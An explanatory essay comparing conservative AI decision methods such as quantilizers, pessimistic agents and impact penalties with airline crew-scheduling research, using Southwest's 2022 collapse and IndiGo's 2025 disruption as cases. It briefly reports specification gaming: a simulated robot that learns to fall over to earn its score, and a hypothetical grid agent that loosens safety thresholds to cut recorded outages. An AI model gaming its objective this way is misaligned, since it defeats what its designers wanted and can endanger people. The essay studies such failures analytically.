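Suppose one ordinary roster in a thousand has a hidden flaw that costs $50,000, and the rest are harmless. Human planners then cause an average of $50 of hidden harm per roster. If the flaw also makes a roster look cheapest, an optimiser picks a flawed roster every time and causes $50,000 of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one only one time in a hundred, for an average of $500. Relying on this limit doesn't require knowing what the flaw is, but it does require knowing that ten times the average harm from ordinary rosters would be acceptable. If an airline's planners already build fragile rosters, that average is large, and the quantilizer's average harm could be up to ten times larger.

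The guarantee also requires that c(a) is never negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it slightly, to cases where hidden benefits have a known limit. Without such a limit, the ordinary average can be misleading, because large hidden benefits in some actions may cancel large hidden harms in others, and the quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. In that case, only copying the ordinary planners has a guarantee. Adding a bonus to the objective for resembling human behaviour does not help either, since a high enough score can outweigh the bonus and lead the system to an action no planner would take.

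MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, a further weakness that matters for cascades. One way this can happen is that increases in probability multiply across decisions. If the software quantilizes three decisions in a row with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it was under human planners. One such sequence is a day of separate choices that together drain the reserves.

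Carey tested the method on three simulated games with flawed scores, using between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts at each. In one game, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward, and the ordinary learning agent learned to fall over. Quantilizers beat the full optimiser on true performance in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in the hopping robot game, with q = 0.01. In the other two games, including the only one where the theory offered a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation, so most of the safety in these experiments seems to have come from copying people.

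### Assuming the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that, unlike a quantilizer, reasons about what it might have misunderstood. The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as evidence comes in. Before each decision, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then scores each plan by the worst result that any of the selected models predicts, and follows the plan with the best score.

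The fog example shows the effect if its costs, including $5,000 per stranding, stay the same but the airline does not know how common delays are.

| Model | Probability | Average cost, single crew | Average cost, with standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays on 2% of days | 75% | $1,100 | $1,300 |
| Delays on 10% of days | 22% | $1,500 | $1,300 |
| Delays on 50% of days | 3% | $3,500 | $1,300 |

The single crew costs $1,260 on average across all three models, so software that minimises expected cost does not pay for the standby. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers the first two models. The worst case for the single crew is then $1,500, so the agent pays for the standby. With β = 0.7, it considers only the first model and chooses the single crew.

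A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new on its own, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. The agent estimates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor decide if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if all its plans have a worst-case value of zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, it will never be the first to cause such an event. The proof uses one model on the agent's list, which matches the real world exactly until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, no evidence can favour the true model over this one. A high enough β therefore keeps this model under consideration, so any plan that causes the event has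 a worst-case value of zero. The agent either chooses something else or calls the mentor.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the probability the agent first gave to the true model and c is the starting probability of the "zero reward" model relative to it. If both are 0.01, keeping this bound at 1% requires a β of 0.999999. The theorem also assumes that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum and that the true world is on the agent's list. That list must include every world up to a certain computational complexity, which makes the agent impossible to run except with very simple models. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they can't say how long that takes.

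Even a practical version would leave two gaps in transport. First, crews get stranded regularly, and the theorem would not cover that harm at an airline where it had already happened. Second, scheduling software is given its objective, so it has no uncertainty about it. Cohen and Hutter's agent has to learn from experience what earns reward, and its protection against unknown harms comes from that uncertainty. The pessimistic agent in the table bought a standby crew only because the example counted the cost of stranding. If the objective omits that cost, pessimism about the weather makes no difference.

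### Asking which changes are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that may change only the features of its surroundings that a user has permitted it to change. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot first looks for the best plan with no side effects, then asks whether certain side effects would be acceptable if they allowed a better plan.

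Since people have limited patience, the agent has to choose its questions well. Zhang and colleagues use *regret*, which is the difference between the best score available in the true situation and the score the agent actually gets. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) writes the maximum regret of a plan π as

ρ(π) = maxₖ [U*(k) − U^π(k)]

where k ranges over the situations that might be true, U*(k) is the best score possible in k, and U^π(k) is the plan's score there. A minimax-regret agent makes this maximum as small as it can.

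Suppose a dispatching program has an acceptable way to cover a flight, but could save $5,000 by cancelling a pilot's day off or $4,000 by using another airline's gate. It hasn't been told whether either is allowed, and it has time for one question. If it asks about the day off, the worst outcome is that the answer is no and the gate would have been fine, a missed saving, or regret, of $4,000. If it asks about the gate, the regret could be $5,000, so it asks about the day off. The calculation uses no probabilities, so the program would ask the same question even if airlines nearly always lent their gates and pilots nearly always kept their days off.

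In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Zhang and colleagues prove that their method finds the question with the smallest maximum regret. They report that it is faster than a more exhaustive search and finds better questions than the best earlier shortcut. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers the harder case in which the agent knows of no safe plan. The agent then tries to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

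The agent can only ask about features in its model. If the model leaves out recovery time between flights, the agent can use up all of that time without asking anyone. The method also needs someone free to answer, and dispatchers are busiest on days when hundreds of crews are out of place.

### Adjusting caution from experience

The designer of a quantilizer has to fix q in advance, and the designer of a pessimistic agent has to fix β. Conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the level of caution as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the rule as

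λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

λ is the level of caution and η sets the size of each adjustment. After each decision the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and α is the average loss that the designer will accept.

With η = 1 and α = 0.05, a failure with loss 1 raises λ by 0.95, and a success with loss 0 lowers it by 0.05. One failure therefore cancels 19 successes, which is the ratio the designer asked for. Adding up the changes over T decisions shows why the rule works in general:

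average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT)

Here λ₀ is the starting level and λ_T is the level after T decisions. If λ starts at 0 and can never exceed 10, the average loss over 1,000 decisions is at most 0.05 + 0.01, or 6%. The 0.01 term shrinks as T grows, whatever pattern the disruptions follow.

To keep λ below some ceiling, the theory requires the system to be *eventually safe*, meaning that beyond some level of caution, the average loss over a fixed number of steps must fall to an acceptable level. A website that can decline to answer probably meets this condition, but an airline in a storm may not, because its most cautious option is to cancel flights, which also strands passengers.

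The rule also has a weakness when failures are rare. After 190 quiet days, λ has fallen by 9.5, and it takes ten days of failures to bring it back. Long calm periods reduce caution, much as cost-cutting reduces slack. The long-run average would still be on target, but that doesn't help passengers travelling during those ten days. Overman and Bayati use the rule to set the weight of an AUP-style penalty, with scores from several overseers in place of the auxiliary goals.

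### How transport planners prepare for trouble

Operations researchers, who design scheduling software, worked on uncertainty long before AI safety researchers did. *Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* describes standard robust optimisation, in which the planner specifies a range of possible values for the uncertain data. The software then looks for a plan that works throughout that range and has the lowest worst-case cost.

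An early version of robust planning, published by Allen Soyster in 1973, protected against every number taking its worst value at once, which can make plans very expensive. In 2004 Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced a *budget of uncertainty*, Γ. Their plans must still work if any Γ of the numbers take their worst values together and the rest take their expected values. The *price of robustness* is the extra cost of such a plan compared with one made for a normal day.

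The single crew in the fog example can absorb 45 minutes of delay before it reaches its legal limit. Suppose its first flight can run up to 30 minutes late, the second and third up to 20 minutes each, and the last up to 10. The stops have no slack, so the delays add up. With a budget of one late flight, the worst total is 30 minutes and the single crew is still legal. With a budget of two, the worst total is 50 minutes, and the software has to assign two crews at a total cost of $2,000 a day. The price of robustness is then $1,000 a day.

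Bertsimas and Sim also showed that a modest budget can protect against more variation than it explicitly allows for. If a constraint depends on n numbers that vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, a budget of Γ keeps the chance of breaking it to at most e^(−Γ²/(2n)). For 100 numbers and a budget of 30, that is about 1%. This bound does not apply when a snowstorm delays a hundred flights together, because the delays are not independent.

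This kind of plan has to work without any changes, but railway dispatchers change plans all day. Christian Liebchen and colleagues therefore developed *recoverable robustness* in the late 2000s, with railway timetables and rolling stock in mind. The planner specifies which disruptions to prepare for, which repairs dispatchers may make, and how much repair is acceptable. The software then looks for a plan that can be repaired within that limit after any of those disruptions. In the fog example, the permitted repair might be to give the afternoon trip to a standby crew whenever the morning trip runs late. The afternoon flights can lose only 30 minutes in total, so this works for every combination of delays above. The plan costs $1,300 instead of $2,000, which lowers the price of robustness to $300.

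### The Dutch reserve-crew study

*Reliable Reserve-Crew Scheduling for Airlines* applies a similar idea to the weeks before a flight, when planners have to replace crew members who fall ill or reach their duty limits. A conventional recovery program assigns the same penalty to every reserve it uses. The study's program bases the penalty on how much each choice raises the *expected shortfall*, the average number of reserve crew members the airline would lack on the day.

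Suppose a base has three reserves and will need none of them with probability 50%, one with 30%, two with 15% and three with 5%. Using one now raises the expected shortfall from 0 to 0.05, using the second raises it to 0.25, and the third to 0.75. The study treats one missing crew member as equivalent to 2,500 minutes of flying, so the penalties for using the three reserves would be 125, 500 and 1,250 minutes. The conventional program applies a penalty of 360 for each. The rising penalty protects the last reserve most because someone specified in the software what reserves are for, whereas the relative reachability calculation protected it least.

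The real calculation tracks the supply of reserves through the day as shifts begin and end. When a crew member is missing, the program assumes that dispatchers will use the reserve whose shift ends soonest, since that person would be least useful later.

The researchers tested the program on 20 cases using schedules from a medium-sized Dutch airline, with simulated absences. The larger cases had 309 flights and 169 crew members, 29 of them on reserve. Compared with the conventional program, it cut the expected shortfall by 56.5%, from 2.23 to 0.97, and raised planned cost by 0.18%. The average number of crew schedule changes on the day of the flights fell from 4.35 to 2.75.

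For crews, more changes earlier on offset some of this benefit. The program altered 4.9 published duties during the preceding month, compared with 1.7 for the conventional one, so the total number of changes rose. The researchers argue, probably correctly, that late changes do more damage to crews' lives and to the operation. The evidence on cancellations is weaker. In one case, the conventional program left all the reserves on early shifts and had to cancel four evening flights, while the new program avoided most of these cancellations. But when the researchers allowed seven or nine possible departure times per flight instead of five, neither program cancelled any flights.

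The program requires the probability of each level of demand for reserves, and it assumes that demand in one part of the day is independent of demand in another. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is a limitation. It may be reasonable for ordinary sickness but not for a storm, which can leave crews out of place all day. They also leave open how many reserves an airline should employ, so managers could still choose too few, and the program would only spread them as well as possible.

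The methods differ in what someone has to supply in advance, and particularly in whether that person has to know about the harm.

| Method | Information needed in advance | Must someone identify the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | A distribution of ordinary actions with tolerable average harm | No |
| Pessimistic agent | A list of models that includes the true one, and a trusted mentor | No |
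| Minimax-regret queries | A list of features, and which ones the agent may change | Yes, as a feature |
| Conformal calibration | A target, a way to observe losses, and a level of caution that is safe | Yes, in the loss |
| Robust optimisation | The possible range of each number, and the budget Γ | Yes, as a cost or constraint |
| Recoverable robustness | The disruptions to prepare for, and the permitted repairs | Yes, as a cost or constraint |
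| Reserve-crew scheduling | The probability of each level of demand, and the price of a shortage | Yes, as a shortage |

### How much capability to allow

Limiting a system may also make it less useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that the right limit can prevent catastrophe and still leave the system better than nothing.

The first result concerns systems that have no limit. If an agent knows its environment well and maximises a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, it is safe only if the objective contains a certain amount of information about what its designer wants. That amount grows as individual outcomes become harder to bring about, because the objective also has to rank acceptable alternatives for when the first choice is unavailable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depended on attributes missing from the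 objective, but this one applies even when the objective includes everything but represents it too crudely. One example is a coding agent for an electricity grid that reduces recorded outages by loosening the safety thresholds that shut equipment down. The proof assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another or, in a second version, that this holds between groups of similar outcomes. It also assumes that what people want is unrelated to what is attainable.

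The positive result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, limits the agent with a penalty. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximise

λ · (expected score on the objective) − KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best policies that someone could choose knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The KL term measures how far P departs from P₀. λ sets how hard the agent optimises, which is not its role in AUP. The theorem is that for any limit above zero on the information in the objective, some objective within that limit and some positive λ produce a better average result than P₀.

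The proof assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in P₀, which look equally good in advance, differ in how good they really are. Then even a slight hint about which ones are better is worth following a little way. But the theorem shows only that a suitable objective and λ exist. It doesn't tell a designer how to find them, and the objective a designer actually uses may not be suitable. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, makes the related criticism that penalties for straying from a safe policy are hard to tune, and that distance from the policy may have little to do with risk.

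Airlines also lack the safe starting point that Marklund and colleagues have in mind. They imagine an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, doing no good but little harm. An airline run by an untrained program would soon stop flying. Goldilocks' Law compares the agent with the uninformed policies, but their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), uses a more suitable comparison, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. It measures the severity of a catastrophe by how much of the benefit of past human activity the agent undoes. For a dispatching program, that would again mean a comparison with human dispatchers.

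## Southwest Airlines, December 2022: rerouting aircraft without counting crews

A storm in late December 2022 led Southwest Airlines, an American carrier, to cancel more than 16,000 flights, which disrupted the trips of about two million people. Other airlines hit by the same storm recovered sooner. At Southwest, human dispatchers decided which flights to cancel in a storm, with help from a program that some of them had designed. The airline had enough pilots, flight attendants and aircraft, but it lost track of where its crews were, and its software could not match them to flights without that information.

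### The Baker and SkySolver

Southwest repaired disrupted schedules with two separate programs. One of them, the Baker, handled aircraft and passengers. Deloitte's case study *Southwest Airlines Baker Group* describes how dispatch supervisors and software developers built it together and named it after Mike Baker, a late colleague who had wanted such a tool. Before the Baker, working out a single solution by hand could take hours.

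In one of Deloitte's examples, an arriving plane needs an unexpected repair. If dispatchers delay its next flight, 260 passengers miss connections, and the crew runs out of legal duty time one flight early and ends up in the wrong city. If they cancel all the plane's remaining flights and rebook everyone, 3,000 passengers arrive about 20 minutes late. Supervisors learned from results like this that an early cancellation often does less harm than a long delay. By Deloitte's figures, the number of passengers delayed two hours or more fell by 95% over two years. The supervisors judged their work by punctuality, the number of cancellations and the share of passengers who reached their destinations. They did not include crew coverage, meaning whether each remaining flight had a crew in the right place that could legally work it.

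Sources disagree about how far the Baker took crews into account. Murray (2023), in *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the Southwest pilots' union that the program "does not effectively account for crew requirements". But Deloitte describes a tool that let dispatchers trace a cancellation's effects on crews, and FICO (2017), an analytics company that gave the Baker an award, said that it minimised the impact on flight and ground crews. Both accounts could be true, because a program can show that a cancellation disrupts some crews' schedules, and even count that against a plan, without checking that the finished plan has a crew for every flight. The praise also dates from years before the collapse. Southwest later promised to align its recovery tools better, which suggests that the union was at least partly right.

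The other program, SkySolver, dealt with pilots and flight attendants. It is a General Electric product that several airlines use and Southwest had customised. In Southwest Airlines' *Earnings Call Transcript* for the fourth quarter of 2022, the chief operating officer explained that it repairs the schedules of individual crew members after a disruption and finds crews for uncovered flights by reassigning people or calling on reserves. The second task depends on the first, because the program can't reassign people whose schedules are out of date. The program can repair a schedule only until that person's next assignment begins, after which a human scheduler has to do it.

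### From 21 to 30 December

Southwest had reason to feel ready. The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022) reports that it had cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving. On 20 December managers told the pilots' union that Chicago Midway might close and Denver would lose some flights, but that management had time to deal with both. According to Murray, management had not put extra crew schedulers on call.

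The storm reached Denver on the evening of Wednesday 21 December, with heavy snow and a temperature of −8°F (−22°C). Southwest had cancelled some flights in advance, but it couldn't keep even to the reduced schedule. Its chief operating officer gave the Senate the company's account in *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections* (Watterson, 2023). The cold affected fuel in ground vehicles and the hydraulics of boarding bridges, and the airline struggled to de-ice its planes. It cancelled almost every Denver flight from the evening of 21 December until the morning of 23 December, and almost every Midway flight from midday on 22 December to the end of 23 December.

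Denver and Midway were Southwest's two largest stations, and a quarter of its crews started and finished work there. Crews generally worked three-day sequences of flights around the country, so a crew that could not leave Denver on Thursday would be missing from flights in other cities on Friday and Saturday. Last-minute cancellations were also rising fast. Murray testified that crew schedulers had already rebuilt the next day's plans around the delays and now had to start again.

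According to the union, on Friday 23 December the Baker produced a recovery plan that did not match the available crews, while SkySolver made separate plans for pilots and flight attendants. *RecovAir* (2025), a simulation study of airline disruption, describes the two programs' plans as contradictory and says SkySolver could not finish a workable plan before its inputs changed. Managers made matters worse by using reserve pilots before overtime volunteers to save money, a policy they reversed later that day.

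By Saturday the crew records had fallen too far behind. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose schedulers can repair 100 schedules an hour with the software and 20 an hour by hand, and each crew's next assignment begins three hours after a cancellation. If a wave of cancellations breaks 300 schedules, the schedulers repair them all in time. If it breaks 400, the last 100 miss the three-hour limit and have to be repaired by hand, which takes another five hours. A third more broken schedules therefore take eight hours to repair instead of three. Any schedules broken by new cancellations during those five hours join the queue and may miss their own limit.

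Southwest's schedulers switched to working manually and told dispatchers they couldn't take any more enquiries. Crews who phoned for instructions, or to report where they were, waited on hold for hours. Some had no hotel rooms, so they couldn't get the legally required rest before another duty day. The union estimates that more than 1,000 pilots were on duty for over 15 hours at some point during the collapse. To bring aircraft and crews together, Southwest also operated 517 empty flights, many on routes where it had cancelled passenger service.

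On Sunday afternoon, executives thought the worst might be over. But at several airports, planes waiting for crews were occupying gates that arriving planes needed. Southwest cancelled more flights to prevent gridlock, but the cancellations undid the crew plans that schedulers had just finished.

On Monday 26 December, the airline gave up on gradual recovery and decided to cut about two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December so that it could move people and planes into position. The reduced schedule had about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000, according to the airline's own review (Southwest Airlines, 2023). Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots travelled as passengers on each day of the collapse. One pilot spent five days travelling only as a passenger and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from base. The reset worked, and Southwest returned to nearly normal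 operations on 30 December.

### Flights, passengers and costs

Southwest told investors that it had cancelled more than 16,700 flights between 21 and 31 December, and the union used the same figure. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023) gives a figure of over 16,900, but this runs to 2 January and includes significantly delayed flights as well as cancelled ones. The department's press release, *DOT Penalizes Southwest Airlines $140 Million for 2022 Holiday Meltdown* (2023), then described all 16,900 as cancelled, which is probably why both numbers are cited as the cancellation total.

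The reset accounts for a large part of either number. Cutting daily flights from 4,000 to 1,500 for three days removes about 7,500 flights, close to half the total. Managers chose those cancellations, although by then they had few alternatives.

Estimates of the cost also vary. Southwest reported an after-tax loss of $620 million from the disruption. The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023) puts the cost at around $825 million, of which about $425 million was lost revenue. The larger figure is probably before tax.

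### Whose fault was it?

Watterson told the Senate that the crew software "didn't stop working" and that a weather problem on 21 December had become a crew-scheduling problem by 24 December. The pilots' union blamed poor preparation for the storm, outdated crew-scheduling technology and processes, and years of bad management.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. SkySolver kept running, as the company said, but it could not use schedules that had passed their limit. On 26 December the chief operating officer told employees that Southwest had aircraft available but its technology could not match crews to them. The union agreed that the weather started the trouble and did not regard software as the root cause. Each side had reasons for its emphasis, since the union negotiates with management over pay and conditions, and executives had to answer to investors and Congress.

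Southwest seems to have had warning of the collapse. In October 2021, storms in Florida set off a similar failure that led to over 2,200 cancellations and cost $75 million. Southwest also added 18 cities in 16 months during the pandemic, and its chief executive admitted in November 2022 that the airline's growth had outpaced its tools. During the collapse, the head of crew scheduling wrote to employees that the company had long been aware of the tools' limitations. Southwest may still not have known about the exact gap in SkySolver. It said that other airlines with the same software had never asked for a fix, and Murray testified that those airlines had used it through the same storm without trouble.

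Weather and a lack of winter equipment caused most of the early cancellations, so the software did not start the collapse. No program cancelled flights on its own authority. The software contributed mainly afterwards, when two programs planned separately and one of them could not work through a backlog. Managers had left that arrangement in place after 2021, and they also decided how many schedulers to have on call and how long to keep trying to fly.

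Some observers also blamed Southwest's route network. Its planes fly from city to city instead of returning to a hub, so a disruption in one city can spread to distant ones. The union rejected this explanation, and an aircraft routing can spread delays without causing crew records to become outdated.

### What the flight data show

*Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses public flight data instead of testimony to investigate how local delays turned into a national failure. The data give each flight's scheduled and actual times but not the number of aircraft waiting at each airport, so the researchers had to infer that number.

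The researchers began with a simulation of Southwest's ten busiest airports that moves through the day in 15-minute steps. Each departing flight needs an available aircraft and then queues for the runway. When aircraft run short, delays and cancellations become more likely. The simulation depends on quantities that outsiders cannot observe, including the number of aircraft at each airport in the morning, the time each plane needs between flights, and the average time spent on taxiing, de-icing and air traffic control. The researchers then looked for values that made the simulation reproduce the real flight times.

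Dawson and colleagues had only four days of failure to learn from, because their data stopped before the reset. They represented the hidden quantities with a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that turns a simple random distribution into a complicated one. A flexible network trained on only four days tends to memorise their quirks. To prevent this, they drew several random samples from the four bad days, repeating some days and omitting others, and trained one network on all the samples together with the normal days. Each sample had its own label, which the network took as an extra input. They then searched for the label that best fitted all the bad days. Because all the labels shared one network, the network was less able to fit the quirks of any one day.

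In a smaller test on four airports, this method was slightly better than the other methods at predicting days of the disruption that were not in its training data, but the margin was only about as large as the variation between its own training runs.

The inferred delays fit the weather. Taxiing, de-icing and similar steps took longer in the severe cold at Denver, Midway and Dallas, but not at Las Vegas, which was not as cold. The model showed no unusual shortage of aircraft anywhere on the first day, but growing shortages at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix over the next three. Nearly half the planes bound for Las Vegas or Phoenix passed through Denver or Midway on the way, which would explain how snow elsewhere caused shortages at the two desert airports. Dawson and colleagues suggest watching aircraft numbers at such airports as an early warning.

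But the model doesn't include crews. A lack of pilots can delay or cancel flights just as a lack of planes can, so some of the inferred aircraft shortage may have been a shortage of crews in the right places. The study is good evidence that disruption spread along aircraft routes in the first four days, but it can't show how much of the later collapse came from SkySolver.

*RecovAir* simulates crews using invented schedules because the real ones are private. In its simulation of the first day of the crisis, a simple rule that assigned any available aircraft and crews did nearly as well as Southwest had, without any empty flights. But Southwest's crew records had not yet broken down that day, and the simulation always had each crew's location.

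### The penalty, and what became of it

In December 2023 the Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million, 30 times the department's previous record for a consumer protection case. It found that the airline had failed to answer customers' calls adequately, notify passengers promptly of changes and pay refunds on time. Southwest denied breaking any rules and settled. The department also closed, without reaching a finding, an investigation into whether Southwest had sold an unrealistic schedule, so the penalty is not an official judgement on the scheduling software.

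Only $35 million of the fine was payable in cash to the government. The department credited Southwest with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to affected passengers, and $72 million for promising to issue $90 million in vouchers by April 2027. Passengers can claim a voucher worth at least $75 when Southwest causes them to arrive three or more hours late.

Southwest paid $24 million of the $35 million cash penalty. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), issued that December, replaced the last $11 million with a credit for the $112.4 million the airline had spent on its operations centre, including new programs for aircraft and crew recovery. The order left the voucher scheme unchanged. Southwest had ranked sixth of the ten largest US airlines for punctuality in 2022 and eighth for completing its flights, and it ranked third on both in the first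 nine months of 2025. The department attributed the improvement to the investment, though rankings also depend on the weather and on how other airlines perform.

### Delta's backlog in July 2024

Delta Air Lines later had a similar failure without a storm. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Other large US airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Its chief executive, Ed Bastian, told customers that one of the airline's crew-tracking tools could not process the number of changes that followed the shutdown. Restarting the computers did not update the crew records. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, which said the airline had turned down its help. Delta's network is built around hubs, so this counts against the view that Southwest's city-to-city network was the main cause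 of its crew backlog.

### Would an impact penalty have helped?

Any impact measure starts from a description of the current state of the world, and Southwest's collapse is a good test of how much errors in that description matter.

Suppose a program like the Baker had included an AUP penalty, which counts changes in how well the system could achieve a set of auxiliary goals. An invented example shows what the penalty might have done. Denver can send out only one of two waiting flights, so the program must cancel either the flight to Omaha, with 100 passengers, or the flight to Tulsa, with 140. Two more flights leave Omaha that evening, and two leave Tulsa. A spare crew in Tulsa can fly both departures from there, but the Omaha departures need the crew arriving from Denver.

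The task score is minus the number of disrupted passengers. The designers also make crewing each evening flight an auxiliary goal worth 10. If the program had left both Denver flights on the schedule, crews could have covered all four evening flights, for a total of 40. Cancelling the Omaha flight reduces that total by 20, while cancelling the Tulsa flight leaves it unchanged.

| | Cancel the Omaha flight | Cancel the Tulsa flight |
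|---|---|---|
| Task score | −100 | −140 |
| Scaled penalty, from the crew records | 20/40 | 0 |
| AUP score, λ = 100 | −150 | −140 |
| Evening flights without a crew, if the spare crew is in Tulsa | 2 | 0 |
| Evening flights without a crew, if the spare crew is in Omaha | 0 | 2 |

Without the penalty, the program cancels the Omaha flight, which leaves two evening flights without a crew. When λ is above 80, it cancels the Tulsa flight instead, and both evening flights have crews. On 21 and 22 December, when the records were still mostly accurate, a similar penalty in the Baker could have steered dispatchers away from the cancellations that broke the most crew schedules, though it could not have kept Denver open.

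Now suppose a scheduler moved the spare crew to Omaha by phone overnight and nobody recorded the change. The program reads the same records, calculates the same penalty and again cancels the Tulsa flight, which disrupts 140 passengers and leaves the two Tulsa departures without a crew. An ordinary program with no penalty would have cancelled the Omaha flight, disrupting 100 passengers and losing no evening flights. The penalty has made the outcome worse, and raising λ only increases the margin by which the program favors cancelling the Tulsa flight.

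The penalty can help even if the records are imperfect. If each uncrewed evening flight disrupts another 120 passengers, and p is the chance that the spare crew is where the records place it, the average number of disrupted passengers is 140 + 240(1 − p) with the penalty and 100 + 240p without it. The penalty therefore helps when p is above about 58%. It cuts the average from 316 to 164 when p is 90%, but raises it from 220 to 260 when p is 50%. Errors in real records would be messier than this, but the benefit would still shrink as the records got worse, which is also when crews were hardest to replace.

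Stale records can also remove the penalty altogether. If a flight appears to have no crew, its auxiliary goal is worth 0 whether or not the program cancels it, so cancelling it costs nothing. Murray testified that on 26 December Southwest cancelled everything it considered uncrewed, although nearly all of those flights had a captain and first officer assigned. An AUP penalty based on the airline's view of its crews would not have objected. (The assignments may have been wrong too, of course. A name in the records did not put a pilot at the gate.)

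Choosing the auxiliary goals at random, as researchers did successfully in small simulations, would not solve the problem, because random goals can only involve things that the program represents. If the union is right that the Baker contained little information about crews, random goals would mostly have concerned aircraft and passengers. The penalty would then have missed the crews, as the Baker did, unless someone had first added crew positions to the model.

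The reset cancelled two-thirds of the schedule for three days, which put thousands of crewing goals out of reach. AUP would therefore have penalised it heavily, even though it ended the collapse. Including goals for the flights of 30 December would not have helped, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses. The program's main objective would have had to give it a reason to accept a few bad days in exchange for a working airline.

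A designer could make the program account for uncertainty about where crews are, for instance by calculating the penalty for several possible crew positions and using the highest. That might work when the program has lost track of only a few crews. If it has lost track of hundreds, almost any cancellation could strand someone, so the penalty would do little to distinguish good choices from bad ones.

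Southwest's repairs focused on the records. It trained extra employees to help crew schedulers in a crisis, improved the electronic messages between crews and schedulers, and set clearer thresholds for raising the alarm. General Electric supplied an upgrade that helps schedulers work through a backlog of broken crew schedules. Newer software can also plan aircraft and crews together. *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines* (Davies et al., 2026) describes one such system, from Lufthansa and Google, which also plans for passengers and which Swiss International Air Lines uses every day. Joint planning would have removed the conflict between the Baker and SkySolver, but it still needs accurate crew positions.

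## IndiGo, December 2025: rosters with too little slack

IndiGo, a budget airline with about two-thirds of India's domestic market, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed another 1,852 between 3 and 5 December 2025, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. The last of a set of new rules on pilots' rest had taken effect a month earlier, and by IndiGo's own figures the airline was 65 captains short of the 2,422 it needed. The regulator later blamed rosters with almost no slack. The case is therefore useful for examining whether an impact penalty can protect slack that is already gone.

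### The new rules and the old rosters

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), announced the rules in January 2024 to reduce pilot fatigue. They raised weekly rest from 36 hours to 48 and cut the number of landings a pilot may make at night from six to two, as Outlook Business' *DGCA Revises Duty Time Limitations Norms For Flight Crew* reports. They also defined night as ending at 6 am instead of 5 am, because people are least alert between 2 am and 6 am, according to Aviation & Defence Universe. Airlines at first had until June 2024 to comply. The regulator then split the change into two phases, starting on 1 July and 1 November 2025, according to the civil aviation minister's *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo* (Naidu, 2025). The November phase contained the limits on night landings.

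An invented example shows how the new rules could leave an old roster short of crews. A crew takes off at 23:00 and lands at 00:30, 02:45 and 05:15. Under the old rules, two of those landings counted as night landings, and the limit was six. Under the new rules, all three count, and the limit is two. The duty would still be legal with only the longer night or only the lower limit, but with both, another crew has to fly the last leg. If the times and cities fit, one extra crew can fly the last legs of two such duties, so the airline needs three crews where it used to need two. If a fifth of its duties are like this, it needs 10% more crews.

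The longer weekly rest has a similar effect. It cuts the hours a pilot can be on duty each week from 132 to 120, or by 9%. A roster that already gave pilots only the minimum rest would have no gaps to absorb that cut.

### A forecast of 3%

In December 2024 IndiGo's chief operating officer told the regulator that the changes would raise the number of crew it needed by about 3%, according to Magzter (2025). The airline later told the regulator that it actually needed 2,186 Airbus captains in October and 2,422 in November, a rise of 10.8%, according to The Week's *IndiGo says ops to be fully normal by Feb 10* (2025). It had 2,357 captains for December. A rise of only 3% from October's requirement would have left about 105 of them spare.

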